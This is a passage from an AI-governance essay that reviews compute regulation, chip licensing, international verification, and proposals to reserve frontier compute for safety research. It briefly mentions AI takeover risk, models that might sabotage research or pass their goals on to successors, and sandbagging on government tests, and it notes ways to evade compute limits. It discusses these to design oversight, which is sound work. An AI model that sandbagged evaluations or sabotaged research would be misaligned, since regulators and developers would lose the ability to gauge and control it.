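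Laufer and colleagues then require the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. This lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49, because the developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 or leave the market. With revenue still split equally, the developer can add nothing and leave all the work to the specialist. The developer gives up 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs. The specialist earns only about 0.005, just enough to keep it in business.

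That is a small fall, but a lower standard can reduce safety more. With an equal split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 makes it profitable for the developer to stop investing in safety, and the specialist then does only what the law requires. A standard of 0.38 would cut safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by stopping, so both companies carry on as before.

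If the companies can renegotiate the revenue split to maximise their joint profit, the developer does half of the safety work under the 0.49 standard but takes about 88 per cent of the revenue, and the specialist's profit falls to zero. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak standard on the specialist backfires.

Regulating both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, each adds 0.5 and earns:

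**0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25**

Both companies earn more than the 0.1875 they got without regulation, and safety doubles. They couldn't reach this outcome through promises alone, because each would save money by doing less once the other had committed. The law makes their promises credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

If the standards divide the work equally, both companies earn more than they would without regulation when the final level is between 0.5 and 1.5. Above 1.5 they earn less, and above 2 they would abandon the product. A regulator might still want a level above 1.5 to protect the public, but it could no longer expect the companies' support.

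The result depends on several assumptions. Customers pay more for a safer product, so the companies would invest in safety even without a law. The developer moves first, and the specialist can make up for whatever the developer neglected. Neither can switch to another partner, and neither risks breaking the rules. Laufer and colleagues also find both effects when companies invest in performance as well as safety, and think the proof would extend to costs that rise more steeply. The result would be much weaker if the specialist could buy a safer model from someone else, or could not repair the original one.

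The model gives governments a reason to be careful about which companies in the supply chain a condition applies to. A government that made cloud customers test the products they build on Claude or GPT, but set no requirements for Anthropic or OpenAI, could give them a reason to leave safety to their customers. Belfield's regime avoids this mistake because it starts with the companies that do the largest training runs. The model does not describe rival frontier developers, so it doesn't show that a chip condition on them would backfire.

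### Chips already in use and chips from elsewhere

A developer that already has 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about a month, even if the regulator refused it new chips. Belfield replies that chips become outdated quickly, so a company that can't buy new ones soon falls behind. If its rivals double their compute every year, a company that starts with the same amount as them has half as much after one year and a quarter after two. A developer that plans to release a dangerous model next month would not feel this effect until well after the release.

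Offline licensing would work on chips already in use, if they could run the necessary software. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* estimates that developing it could take less than a year, but warns that well-funded users might tamper with it or forge licences. Chips with stronger protection would take several years to develop.

Licensing each chip separately would not by itself limit the size of a training run, even if every licence worked perfectly. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed performs about 10^21 operations in a month. If 100,000 chips each have a licence for that amount, their owner can combine them for a 10^26 FLOP run without exceeding any single licence. To prevent this, the authority would have to know which chips work together. Limiting the connections between chips would help less than it once would have, because Google DeepMind researchers reported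 in 2025 that they could train a comparable model with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

Foreign chip supply has grown since Belfield wrote that China was years or decades away from making its own advanced chips. Huawei's chips may still be less useful than Nvidia's for frontier training, but a Chinese developer refused American chips now has a real alternative. A Secure Chips Agreement without China could therefore recreate the race in which the rule covers only one side.

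The draft by Scher and colleagues addresses this gap by making China a founding member and monitoring chip factories throughout the coalition. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This would close the gap if China agreed, but the other proposals are attractive partly because they don't need China's agreement.

### How one state could check another

The United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. Scher and colleagues propose looking for them with a combination of sales records, satellite images, electricity use, whistleblower reports and short-notice inspections. They consider a data centre with 100,000 H100s hard to hide and think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

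Under the proposal's assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP. A hidden cluster of 100 would take about four months, and one of 1,000 about 12 days. The clusters that inspectors are least sure of finding could therefore break the ban before the next quarterly update of the chip register, or soon after it.

After finding a cluster, inspectors also have to establish what it is doing. A state may claim that its chips are answering users' questions when they are training a new model. The draft gives inspectors continuing physical access because they cannot remotely verify how today's chips are used. Scher and colleagues expect secure methods of remote verification to take two to five more years to develop, and possibly longer to install.

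Inspectors would see training code and data, which companies and armies want to keep secret. The draft forbids inspectors from removing storage devices or data, but they would still remember what they read. Belfield prefers lighter checks, in which inspectors examine randomly chosen chips to see whether anyone has tampered with the chips' monitoring equipment. He notes that Soviet objections to inspections blocked arms control agreements during the Cold War, and that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. These lighter checks would be easier to negotiate, but they depend on monitoring equipment that the chips do not yet have.

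### When developers need less compute

Better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with fewer operations. If the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, a result that takes C operations today will take:

**C ÷ g^t after t years**

Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3, from a study of language models published in March 2024. The study is old for this field and predates OpenAI's o-series models, which improve their answers by computing for longer when a user asks a question. Using a factor of 6 instead would change the results substantially.

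| Time from now | Compute needed at 3 times a year | Compute needed at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would fall below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 after about 25 months at the slower rate, or about 15 months at the faster rate. Progress can also come in jumps. The same 2024 study credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

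A compute threshold is only a legal proxy for what a model can do. As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold misses models that would once have needed enough compute to exceed it. It may also cover more models that are no longer exceptional, because developers keep making their training runs larger.

The proposals disagree about which of these problems to fix. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it keeps covering only a few frontier systems. Scher and colleagues expect to lower theirs because they want to prevent anyone from reaching a certain level of ability. Raising the threshold makes sense if the main danger comes from abilities nobody has seen before. It makes little sense for a known danger, such as help with a biological weapon, because a model that provides such help is still dangerous after a newer model overtakes it.

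Lowering the threshold has a drawback too, because a regulator that started with a handful of companies would soon have to supervise many more. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a set score on a broad range of tests with less compute than its predecessors. The regulator would then react only after the more efficient model had been trained, so it would need a generous safety margin.

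The US–China draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it. Either the United States or China could therefore keep an outdated threshold in place by not approving the change.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient training. They admit this is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on compute will fail if algorithms keep improving. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, which would make interviews and whistleblower schemes practical. However, this research is much easier to hide than a data centre, and a ban could stop work that makes models safer or cheaper to run.

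A more modest regulator could use compute only to identify which models need closer supervision, as the EU does, and base its next steps on test results. But withholding chips would give it less power over developers as compute needs fell. A result that takes 100,000 chips a month to produce today would take about 11,000 chips after two years if compute needs fell threefold each year, and about 2,800 if they fell sixfold. If a developer were denied 2,800 new chips, it could probably find them second-hand or rent them from several suppliers.

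## Proposals to reserve a share of compute for safety

A regulator could let developers keep their chips but set rules for how they use them. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI progress, but didn't ask any company to slow down yet. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control.

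Two groups responded with detailed plans in early August. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, proposed rules on how companies divide their compute. The Institute for Progress, the think tank that estimated China's remote access to chips, preferred incentives.

### Four ways to slow the frontier

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options, all of which assume enforcement by the federal government.

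| Option | What a company must do | What auditors must check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving its frontier models, including internal ones | That all its compute serves outside customers |
| Minimum shares | Use, for example, 70 per cent of its compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research | How it divides its compute and what it publishes |
| Age limit | Use only models that finished training at least nine months ago for AI research | Which uses of a model count as AI research |
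| Risk ceiling | Keep its estimated risk of causing an existential catastrophe below, for example, 1 per cent a month | Everything that affects the risk |

The government could order a pause in training with almost no preparation by requiring companies to use all their compute for customers. Their engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run, and the companies might stockpile training data for use after the pause.

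Under the minimum shares, a company with 100,000 chips would use 70,000 for customers and 25,000 for safety research, leaving 5,000 for developing stronger models. It could follow this rule for longer than it could sustain a pause, because it could keep earning money. The company would have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy data generated by AI. Otherwise an outside firm could pose as a customer, use the company's models to produce training data and sell it back. The government would also measure how fast models were improving and adjust the shares if necessary.

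The age limit would matter most if AI systems were rapidly speeding up AI research. If a company finished a much better model every three months, its researchers would have to work with one three generations old. The limit would hardly affect the company if models barely improved in nine months, so people who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development have less reason to oppose the limit. It would also delay the arrival of models capable enough to sabotage research or train their successors to share their goals.

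For the risk ceiling, the government would appoint several outside assessors with the same access as employees. They would estimate the risk from each company's operations over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. A company could stay below the ceiling by monitoring its models more closely, choosing safer training methods or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. It would have to slow down only if these measures weren't enough.

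The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run risk ceiling would be the best of the four. Fixed compute shares gain most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, but time is more valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models can help with safety research. The ceiling is also the hardest option to carry out, so the group would start with simpler rules and choose either the shares or the age limit as an intermediate step.

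The figure of 1 per cent a month comes from a worked example in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation reduces this to about 40 per cent. If three companies each run an independent risk of 1 per cent a month, their combined risk after 17 months is:

**1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40**

After 34 months the total risk would be 64 per cent. A monthly ceiling therefore limits the total risk only if the regulator also limits how long companies can operate near that ceiling. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that even 1 per cent is enormously high. For comparison, it cites the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours.

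### Why safety research would have to be public

A rule that reserves compute for safety seems to require a definition of safety research. Such a definition is hard to write because the same experiment can make a model safer and more capable. Research into how models follow instructions, for example, might reduce accidents and also make a product more useful. The company knows far more than an auditor about an experiment's purpose.

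The AI Futures Project would avoid most of these arguments by requiring companies to publish the code and results of work done on the reserved compute. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and would give a company a $30 million advantage if it kept the result secret. If it had to publish, its rivals could use the result too, and its advantage might be worth only $5 million, so it would do better to run the experiment on its unreserved compute. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, without deciding whether each project was about safety.

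If companies had to publish the reserved research, they might do it on older or simpler systems to avoid revealing their best algorithms. The findings might then not apply to the models that matter most. If companies could keep more of the work secret, they could study their latest systems, but they could also hide more capability research.

The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 per cent, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capability research. With advance approval, companies could withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions, but the auditors would ensure that any progress on capabilities became public. Once the arrangement was producing useful safety work, the government would raise the minimum, perhaps to 25 per cent. Companies could also meet the minimum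 by donating compute to outside safety organisations.

This makes it less attractive to disguise capability research as safety research, but it doesn't give companies a reason to do good safety research. A company could meet its minimum by publishing thousands of trivial experiments. Somebody would still have to judge whether the reserved compute was producing useful work. That is easier than classifying every experiment, because outside researchers could read the results and help.

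The AI Futures Project also considers an alternative without full publication. Auditors would verify that the work was about safety and estimate how much it could improve the company's models, and the government would adjust the minimum accordingly. This would let companies study their best systems, but auditors would have to make the difficult judgements that publication is meant to avoid.

### Incentives instead of fixed shares

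In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers, building new applications, making models safer or protecting society against misuse.

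Both plans would move compute in the same directions, but the AI Futures Project would require the shift, while Fist and colleagues would reward it. Fist and colleagues are cautious because the evidence of acceleration is mixed, and they worry that a needless slowdown would delay benefits such as new medicines. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models were on a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

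They set five criteria for any policy adopted now. It should:

- target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- avoid slowing the spread of existing AI as far as possible;
- cost little, or bring other benefits, if the feared risks never appear;
- avoid putting more careful companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody could easily misuse.

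A permanent 70 per cent customer minimum would fit the first and third criteria poorly, because it would restrict ordinary research even if automated research turned out to be harmless. A small pilot would fit them better.

Fist and colleagues want companies to voluntarily publish how they divide their compute between training, other research and customers. They would use legislation to require information about risk management and serious incidents. Voluntary disclosure could help the government set sensible thresholds, but the companies with the most worrying figures would have the least reason to publish them.

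They also want Congress to give CAISI, the government's testing centre, at least $84 million a year, about eight times its reported budget. CAISI could then place staff inside companies and sign contracts with them, for example to subsidise compute for teams that work on keeping models under human control. A subsidy would give the government something to withdraw, but like other public money, it would matter little to a company that spends billions on compute.

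### Who should give up the compute

Extra compute for safety has to come from either customers or capability research, the work that makes models more powerful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two sources. Its model has a single lab and a regulator, whereas Gan's earlier model had three racing labs.

As before, the model covers a dangerous period that lasts 18 months at full speed and ends when AI surpasses top experts in nearly every field. The lab's total compute doubles every six months. The lab uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers.

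During this period there is some chance each month that humans permanently lose control of AI. Part of the danger depends on how long the lab operates at each level of capability, and part comes from each increase in capability, however slowly it happens. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger. If H is the danger added up over the whole period, then:

**chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)**

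A 75 per cent chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Halving H would reduce the chance to 50 per cent.

Safety research has diminishing returns in the model. Half of the lab's initial rate of safety learning comes from models already in use and needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute given to safety. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 per cent therefore speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth.

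The regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe within two limits. The service budget caps customers' losses, in Gan's main case at 11.5 per cent of the value they would have received during the 18 months. The deadline, which represents the threat of a rival overtaking the lab, prevents any level of capability from arriving more than 12 months late.

If the lab takes safety compute from customers, they get less service during the dangerous period, but better models arrive on schedule. If it takes the compute from capability research, progress slows and safety knowledge has more time to build up before each new capability level. However, the lab also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will no longer need once the dangerous period ends.

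Where the lab should get the extra safety compute depends on how much of the freed compute customers could use after the dangerous period. In Gan's main case, the threshold is 63.5 per cent of the lab's total compute. If customers could use more than that, they would lose a lot from delay, and the lab should take the extra safety compute from their current share. If they could use less, the lab should also take some from capability research. This threshold applies to customers' share after the period ends, so regulators can't use it to set the share of compute reserved for safety.

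With the 11.5 per cent service budget, the lab could reduce the customers' share from 45 to about 35 per cent and raise the safety share from 5 to nearly 15. That would cut the modelled chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 58 per cent. The chance would fall to 51 per cent if the lab used more of the safety compute early, starting with more than a third of its compute in safety research and returning to 5 per cent by the halfway point in capability. If the chance at full speed were 25 per cent, the same approach would reduce it to 14 per cent.

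Early safety research helps more because its results protect against all later danger. Customers also lose less when the lab reserves compute early, since its models are weaker and it has fewer chips then.

Like those in Gan's earlier model, these percentages aren't forecasts. They rest on the AI Futures Project's example and on assumed hazard functions, which describe how danger changes with capability and time. The model assumes, for example, that half of the danger at full speed depends on time and that three-quarters falls in the second half of capability development. Gan also sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause achieves the example's 40 per cent figure. The model therefore shows what follows if safety research works well, but provides no evidence that it does.

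The model includes only one lab, which has no motives of its own and cannot hide how it uses its compute, and the lab's rival never reacts. The threshold also depends heavily on how much customers are assumed to value extra service. If that value levels off faster than Gan's main case assumes, capability research should contribute no matter how much compute customers could use later.

### What a 5 per cent research share would do

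In Gan's main case, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for capability research. The AI Futures Project's example would leave 5 per cent for this research. For a lab that previously used 50 per cent, and with everything else equal:

**new pace ÷ old pace = √(5 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.32**

Cutting research compute by 90 per cent would therefore slow progress to about 32 per cent of its previous pace, so ten months of progress would take nearly 32 months.

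If the lab kept adding chips, doubling its compute every six months, 5 per cent of its chips after 20 months would be as many as 50 per cent at the start. By Gan's formulas, the lab would complete the 18-month period in about 33 months, 15 months late, and miss the model's 12-month deadline.

The AI Futures Project expects some of the safety research to also improve capabilities, and assumes this would help as much as giving capability research another 5 per cent of compute. The pace would then be about 45 per cent of the original, and the lab would finish roughly 10 months late. A fairly small overlap between safety and capability research could therefore determine whether the lab met the deadline.

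### How much compute goes to safety now

According to Gan, Anthropic estimated that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. The estimate relied on best-effort labels and covered only that week, so it may not represent the whole year. If research used 70 per cent of all Anthropic's compute, for instance, safety would get about 4 per cent of the total, roughly a sixth of a 25 per cent minimum.

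The customer minimum would be an even larger change in absolute terms. Gan calculates from Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement with the US securities regulator that paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The rest included research, internal use and free users, who might count towards a 70 per cent minimum. In Gan's model, some of the compute for extra safety work should come from capability research whenever that research uses more than about 64 per cent of a lab's compute. Anthropic's capability research may well exceed that share, but the accounts don't separate research from free and internal use.

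Anthropic says in the same document that it manages its compute as one pool and does not assess it by individual workload. An auditor couldn't use accounts like these to enforce minimum shares. Companies would first have to label their computing jobs consistently and keep records an outsider could check.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than humans, and publicly promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to this. Managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned.

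Tech Brew relays a later New Yorker report that the team got only about 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute. In a 2024 letter, OpenAI described the promise as covering AI safety in general, so other teams' work might count towards it, though OpenAI would still have to show how much compute those teams had used.

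The promise's vagueness made this difficult. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. The promise was also tied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the company's capacity as that capacity grew. As a rough illustration, a fifth of the 0.2 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2023 would be about 2 per cent of the 1.9 gigawatts it had two years later.

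A legal minimum would have to specify the total that the percentage applies to, the period over which companies must meet it and how to count older chips. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't require companies to reserve any compute for safety.

### Objections and replies

**Companies could relabel capability research** as safety research or as service to customers. To guard against this, the AI Futures Project would rely on publication of the research done with the reserved compute. For the compute used to serve customers, it would rely on auditors with broad internal access and on limits on training data. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh.

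Cloud companies' records would help only a little. They might show that a company is running a model rather than training one, but the model's outputs can be used as training data, so auditors would also need to know who received the outputs and how they were used. A company might also train its models to do badly on the tests that the government uses to adjust the shares. The AI Futures Project suggests giving a model extra training on the tested tasks to reveal hidden abilities, and using AI systems to search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to do badly.

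**Foreign rivals could catch up.** The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by four to eight months. It thinks China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms. A slowdown would give them less to copy, and American companies could use the time to protect their models from theft. China might also decide to slow down. If it instead came close to overtaking the United States, American companies could speed up again.

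The point about copying is persuasive, but the year is the group's own estimate, and publishing safety research would give Chinese companies some new information. A more serious problem with the plan to speed up again is that American companies might abandon the slowdown just as their models became most dangerous, which is when the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable. The group would prefer an international agreement and sees a domestic slowdown partly as practice for one.

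**A government could misuse the rules.** The AI Futures Project admits that officials could use risk assessments to punish a company they disliked, since bias in an assessor's judgement would be hard to prove. The disputed export order against Anthropic in June makes this a realistic concern. The group considers compute shares harder to misuse because the same percentage would apply to every company and breaches would be easier to see.

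The same percentage can still affect companies very differently. About half of OpenAI's computing capacity served users in 2025, whereas Anthropic's paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of its compute spending in early 2026. These figures measure different things, but a 70 per cent minimum would probably require a bigger change from Anthropic. A government that wanted to favour one company could set the minimum at a level that suits it. Phasing in the minimum on a published schedule would give each company time to find customers and make it harder for officials to change the percentage for political reasons.

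**Auditors may not be able to estimate risk accurately enough.** Estimating whether a company's monthly risk is 0.5 or 2 per cent is harder than measuring its compute shares, which mostly requires access and good records. Assessors must judge the likelihood of events that have never happened, so they can't compare their past estimates with results. The AI Futures Project notes that an outside risk report by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, contains no numerical estimates of risk.

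Averaging several assessors' estimates would reduce the influence of any one careless or biased member of the group. Averaging would not help if all the assessors relied on the same mistaken theory. Companies would also press the assessors to report low risks. The AI Futures Project warns that a badly run risk ceiling could displace simpler rules that are harder to cheat.

The proposal is to try out the rules before they are urgently needed. The government and companies would choose auditors in advance, agree what the auditors could see, and test a minimum safety share of 5 to 20 per cent of compute. The group's members disagree about whether a severe slowdown would already be worthwhile, but they all support starting with a moderate one. A trial could show whether companies can keep the necessary records and whether the published safety research is useful, but not whether an assessor's estimate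 of 1 per cent a month is correct.
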